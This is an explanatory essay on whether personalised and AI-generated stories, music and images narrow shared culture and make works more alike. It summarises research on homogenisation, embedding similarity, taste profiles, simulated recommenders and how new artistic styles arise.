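Audiences were scattering long before generative models. *Seinfeld*, one of the biggest American comedies of the 1990s, drew a third of the audience share of 1960s hits such as *The Beverly Hillbillies*, according to a 1998 article that Chwe quotes. Cable television had given people more channels to choose from. The worry about works made for one person is also old. In 1995 David Weinberger, who ran a web marketing company, argued that a newspaper tailored to each reader would lose part of its value, because readers would no longer know what their community was expected to know.

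Young people's habits may show where this leads. In MIDiA Research's *The Music Industry's Personalization Paradox* (2026), only about a third of 16-to-19-year-olds said they talked about music with friends or family at least once a month. People aged 65 and over were the only group less likely to do so, although the teenagers spent more hours streaming music than any other age group. MIDiA attributes this to personalised and often passive listening. A single survey can't establish that cause, or show that today's teenagers talk about music less than their parents did at the same age. Some may send each other clips without thinking of that as a conversation.

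If culture had already fragmented, personalised works would not be the only reason people have less in common. They could still do much further harm, because losing a shared work matters more when people have few of them. Two colleagues who know 40 of the same films and series could lose ten and hardly notice, but if they knew only four and lost three, they would have just one left to discuss.

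## Whether generated works grow alike, and where new styles come from

Two people can read different works that are still much alike. Suppose Joan asks for a ghost story set on a night bus and a colleague asks for one set in a lighthouse. The stories have different characters and ghosts, and share hardly a sentence. Yet both may have no subplot, describe fear as a tightening chest, and end with the narrator explaining what the haunting meant. Researchers call this growing likeness homogenisation.

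*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) found these habits by comparing 10,272 human short stories with stories that five AI models wrote from the same premises. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words.

| What happens in the story | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Bodily sensations convey the emotions | 81% | 38% |
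| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The text refers to specific books or authors | 24% | 47% |

Russell and colleagues looked for features that set the sources apart, so the table makes the stories look more different overall than they are. But it shows how two stories can be alike in many other ways even when they differ in everything their readers asked for.

### Why different requests get similar works

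A request leaves most of a story open. Joan specified a driver and a passenger with no reflection, but not the number of scenes, the order of events or the kind of ending. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) compares a generative model to a program that unpacks a compressed file by guessing whatever is missing, and treats these guesses as a root cause of homogenisation. Users may all send different requests, but a few models trained on similar data fill in the details they leave out.

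The guesses tend to be conventional, partly because companies tune their trained models to please human raters. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a hopeful ending and 45% prefer a bleak one. A model tuned only to win the most votes would make every ending hopeful. Companies usually stop well short of this extreme, but their tuning still shifts the output toward what the majority prefers. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), research has most consistently identified this tuning as the main cause of the loss of variety.

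Tuning also works less reliably where tastes differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each of several hundred answers to open-ended requests. They then tested the kind of model that companies use to score answers during tuning, and found that its scores matched people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or liked several answers about equally.

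### Measuring likeness

Researchers usually convert each text into a list of numbers, or embedding, and compare the lists. If a and b are two embeddings, their cosine similarity is

Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how this works. In this example, they represent how much a sentence is about time, water and crime.

| Sentence | Time | Water | Crime | Similarity to the first sentence |
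|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The years trickle past | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Time is a thief | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |

The river and the thief are quite different ideas, but the two sentences score 0.69 because both are about time. Two answers to the same request may therefore score high only because both answer it.

### Better stories that resemble one another

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some had no help, some could get one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

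Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than stories by people who wrote alone. Most of the gains went to writers who had done badly on an earlier creativity test, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing. But the ideas also made the stories more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are about a tenth of the full range of similarity scores among people who wrote alone, so someone who read two of the stories probably wouldn't notice.

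Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, since each writer does better by accepting AI help while readers as a group get a narrower choice. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends the experiment with 300 plots that a model wrote as ten different characters. It suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same kind of help, not from AI itself.

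The effect could also be much larger once most people use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. Let x be the share of people who use AI. If two human works differ by H on average, two AI-assisted works by A, and one of each by B, then

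variety = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

Suppose two human works differ by 0.6 on average, a human work and an AI work also differ by 0.6, and two AI works differ by 0.3. When half of people use AI, variety, measured as the average difference between any two works, falls from 0.6 to 0.525. When the other half join them, it falls to 0.3, a drop three times as large as the first. A small decline while few people use AI therefore doesn't mean that later declines will be small. If AI works differed more from human works than human works do from each other, a few of them could even add variety.

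For one task, the researchers asked people and AI to explain why the stars are disappearing one by one. In the published examples, people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. The AI suggested a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

### Whether the models share one mind

Jiang and colleagues call the problem the "Artificial Hivemind". They sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. For the 25 models they describe in detail, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

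In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these numbers look worse than they are. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 seem very high, although Jiang and colleagues offer such pairs only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent hivemind therefore came from answering the same request, but not all of it, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

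The critics' own results show little variety. They asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 50 metaphors about time each, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of human writers might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting answers from people online, but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

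Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, avoided this problem by using stories that people had posted on Reddit between 2014 and 2024. They took 44 writing prompts with several human stories each, and had ten models write from the same prompts. In each comparison, a judge read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. If one of the two came from the same source as the first story, a random choice would pick it 50% of the time. For most of the models, the judge picked it 80% to 90% of the time. When the first story was by a person, the judge picked another person's story only 30.8% of the time, so a human story was usually closer to a model's version than to another human's.

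A model did most of the judging, but it agreed with human judges 82% of the time. The comparison is also between one model and many people, and two stories by the same person might be as alike as two by the model. This would be unfair in a test of talent, but it is reasonable here because a service that writes for a million readers with one model uses that model in place of many authors.

Russell and colleagues reached a similar result with much longer stories. Human stories were 22% more spread out than those of the average model, and 24.7% of them were among the rarest tenth of all stories, compared with 7.1% of AI stories. The second comparison is less convincing than it looks because five out of every six stories in the collection came from AI, so an AI story was bound to have more near neighbours.

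Asking models to be different has had limited effect. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model the earlier stories and told it to write something as unlike them as possible, but the new stories remained much closer to other AI stories than to human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

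### Whether a taste profile brings variety back

None of those tests gave the model any information about a reader. If a system knows that Joan dislikes tearful speeches and her colleague loves them, it should write them different stories. This could increase the variety across all readers while reducing what each reader sees. Measured as variance, the two add up:

total variety = average variety within each person's works + variety between people

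Suppose each story has a fright score from 0 to 10. Without profiles, Joan and her colleague each get one story scoring 4 and one scoring 6, so the variety within each person's stories is 1 and the variety between the two people is 0. With profiles, Joan gets two 3s and her colleague gets two 7s, so the variety within is 0 and the variety between is 4. Total variety has quadrupled from 1 to 4, but each person's own stories are less varied.

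Some evidence suggests that profiles narrow what one person gets. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every tested model left out more useful answers when it had a profile of the user. The evidence for more variety between people is weaker. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) found that personalised AI help raised creativity scores among the best third of the campaigns people made with it. But creativity scores don't measure how much campaigns differ from each other, and the paper calls its evidence on homogenisation in joint work indirect.

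Results from REBECA, the picture generator that learns from past ratings, suggest a mixed answer to whether generated works grow alike, since its profiles helped with style but hardly with subject matter. A profile may change the features it mentions and leave the rest at the model's usual settings.

Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to Joan's situation. In one arrangement, people supplied the ideas and an AI wrote the text. In another, they swapped roles. The texts were more varied when people did the writing, and for the scientific puzzles, those human-written texts were also more varied than what people produced alone. If this holds for longer works, Joan's idea about the night bus won't do much to make her story distinctive, because a model makes all the later choices.

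Variety rose in most arrangements when Nguyen and colleagues used five different models and many invented personas instead of one model. A story service could do this without knowing anything about Joan. But everyone in the study did the same few tasks, whereas real users ask for different things and so at least get different subjects. Nobody seems to have compared stories generated from a thousand real readers' profiles with a thousand human stories that those readers chose.

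### Fifteen rounds of simulated shopping

Even a system that starts with varied suggestions could narrow over time if it keeps learning from what people pick. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated this with software agents in place of customers, 5,000 shopping for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. A language model gave each agent a personality based on a real Amazon customer's purchases. In each of 15 rounds, every agent saw a list of products and picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices.

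One study compared two traditional recommenders, which score products one by one, with two generative ones. A generative recommender represents each product as a short string of codes and writes out the codes of the product it suggests. The generative systems generally kept showing each agent a wider range of products, and different agents' lists became alike more slowly. But the codes could become concentrated in fewer combinations over the rounds. Larger models kept more of the codes in use and were less likely to lose niche products.

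These results apply only partly to generated art. All four systems chose from existing products, so no agent saw anything newly made. The finding about codes is more relevant because Kuaishou's system turns similar codes into new videos, so a shrinking set of codes would presumably make those videos more repetitive. A generator could also narrow what people see much further, because it isn't limited to a catalogue. The shoppers were language models, too. If models share tastes as well as writing habits, simulated shoppers may be more alike than real ones, and less likely to get bored.

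### Where new styles would come from

Klinge and colleagues explain most clearly why generated art might not produce new styles. Kitsch uses styles audiences already know, so it depends on other artists to invent them. Someone who wanted to make kitsch in 1900 would not have come up with cubism, because it would have confused customers. If generated art works the same way, it needs a steady supply of new styles from people who are not trying to please everybody.

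That supply could shrink if fewer artists can make a living. Suppose 100,000 professional musicians each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a style that others take up. Together they would start about ten new styles a year, and if a third of them quit, that would fall to fewer than seven. Models would then have fewer new styles to learn from. They would also learn from more AI-made work, and *Narrowing the Horizon* cites several studies in which training on model output worsened the loss of variety.

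Recombining old things can produce something new. Many human styles began as combinations, and a listener who asks for klezmer-influenced rap with Beach Boys harmonies may be the first person to hear it. But a combination becomes a style only when other people pick it up, so a song that stays on one listener's phone can't start a movement, however original it is.

People who could never make art before might replace some of the lost inventors. With the same invented numbers, 2 million amateurs would make up for the professionals who quit if each had a 1 in 600,000 chance of starting a style, a sixtieth of a professional's chance. That requirement seems modest. Waldfogel's work on digitisation is also encouraging, because some works that publishers and labels would have rejected became hits. Doshi and Hauser's experiment is less encouraging, because AI ideas brought the weaker writers up to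 the level of the stronger ones but also made the stories more similar. If two million people all get the same help, they may produce many competent songs but few that anyone would want to imitate.

Artists can also deliberately do what the models don't. If generated stories all have tidy plots and clear morals, a writer can stand out with flashbacks, loose ends and a hero who is hard to like. This seems likely, because readers who are tired of one kind of story will look for another. But the advantage may not last long. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that a model trained further on an author's books could imitate the author well enough to win over trained writers. Suppose a new style earns its inventor an extra $10,000 a year until the imitations arrive. She earns $30,000 for the risk if that takes three years, but only $5,000 if it takes six months. Some people would invent styles without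 being paid for it, as they always have, but they still need time and an income.

Companies could also train models to produce novel work, and researchers already have training methods that reward variety. Difference from existing works is easy to measure, but a page of random letters differs greatly from every novel ever written, so a company would also have to reward quality. If it measures quality by asking people what they like, it brings back much of the pull towards the familiar.

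A personalised system has one advantage in inventing new styles, which is that little is lost when an experiment fails. A studio that tries a strange new kind of film may lose $100 million, while a generator that tries a strange new kind of story on Joan wastes ten minutes of her time if she hates it. With a million users, a company could test more odd ideas in a week than publishers could in a decade, and then show the successful ones to other people. Companies may not do this, though, because Joan may cancel her subscription after the third failure, and they would be paying for experiments that their rivals could copy.

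### Whether people could get tired of it all

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel worries about too much supply rather than too little novelty. In March 2025, people used ChatGPT to turn their photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli, and the results filled social media for days. Hoel compared this to repeating a word until it sounds meaningless, which psychologists call semantic satiation. He feared that endless imitation would make art meaningless in the same way, and called this a "semantic apocalypse".

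Scott Alexander replied the following month in an essay, "The Colors of Her Coat". Medieval painters got their finest blue from lapis lazuli, a stone brought from Afghanistan, and the colour must have amazed people who rarely saw it. Today people hardly notice a blue shirt. Alexander argues that abundance has been dulling people's sense of wonder for centuries. Following the writer G. K. Chesterton, he thinks the answer is to practise seeing common things as though for the first time.

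This is good advice for a viewer, but it helps an artist less. A viewer can decide to look more carefully at a Ghibli film, but the studio can't make a million other people do so, and it had no say in how many imitations they saw first. The comparison with blue is also incomplete, because cheap blue paint let artists make new kinds of pictures, whereas a thousand imitations of one studio mostly add more of the same.

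If generated works are as alike as the studies of stories suggest, people should tire of them sooner. Suppose each similar story Joan has read recently reduces her enjoyment of the next by 5%. After ten of them, she would enjoy a story about 60% as much as she would have without them. If only five of the ten were similar, she would enjoy it about 77% as much. A system could delay her boredom by varying what it writes, and the company running it has a commercial reason to make it do so if bored subscribers leave.

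People may also tire of such things more slowly than Hoel fears. Klinge and colleagues review psychological research in which people generally prefer what is familiar and easy to take in. According to one theory they describe, people want comforting, conventional works when they feel vulnerable and more demanding ones when they feel secure. If so, Joan might enjoy her fortieth cosy ghost story after a bad day at work but find it tedious on holiday.

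Researchers could test Hoel's fear by showing one group of people fifty Ghibli imitations over a week and another group fifty pictures in other styles, then having both groups watch the same Ghibli film. If Hoel is right, the first group should enjoy it less. Some members of each group could watch the film a month later instead, to test whether any effect wears off.
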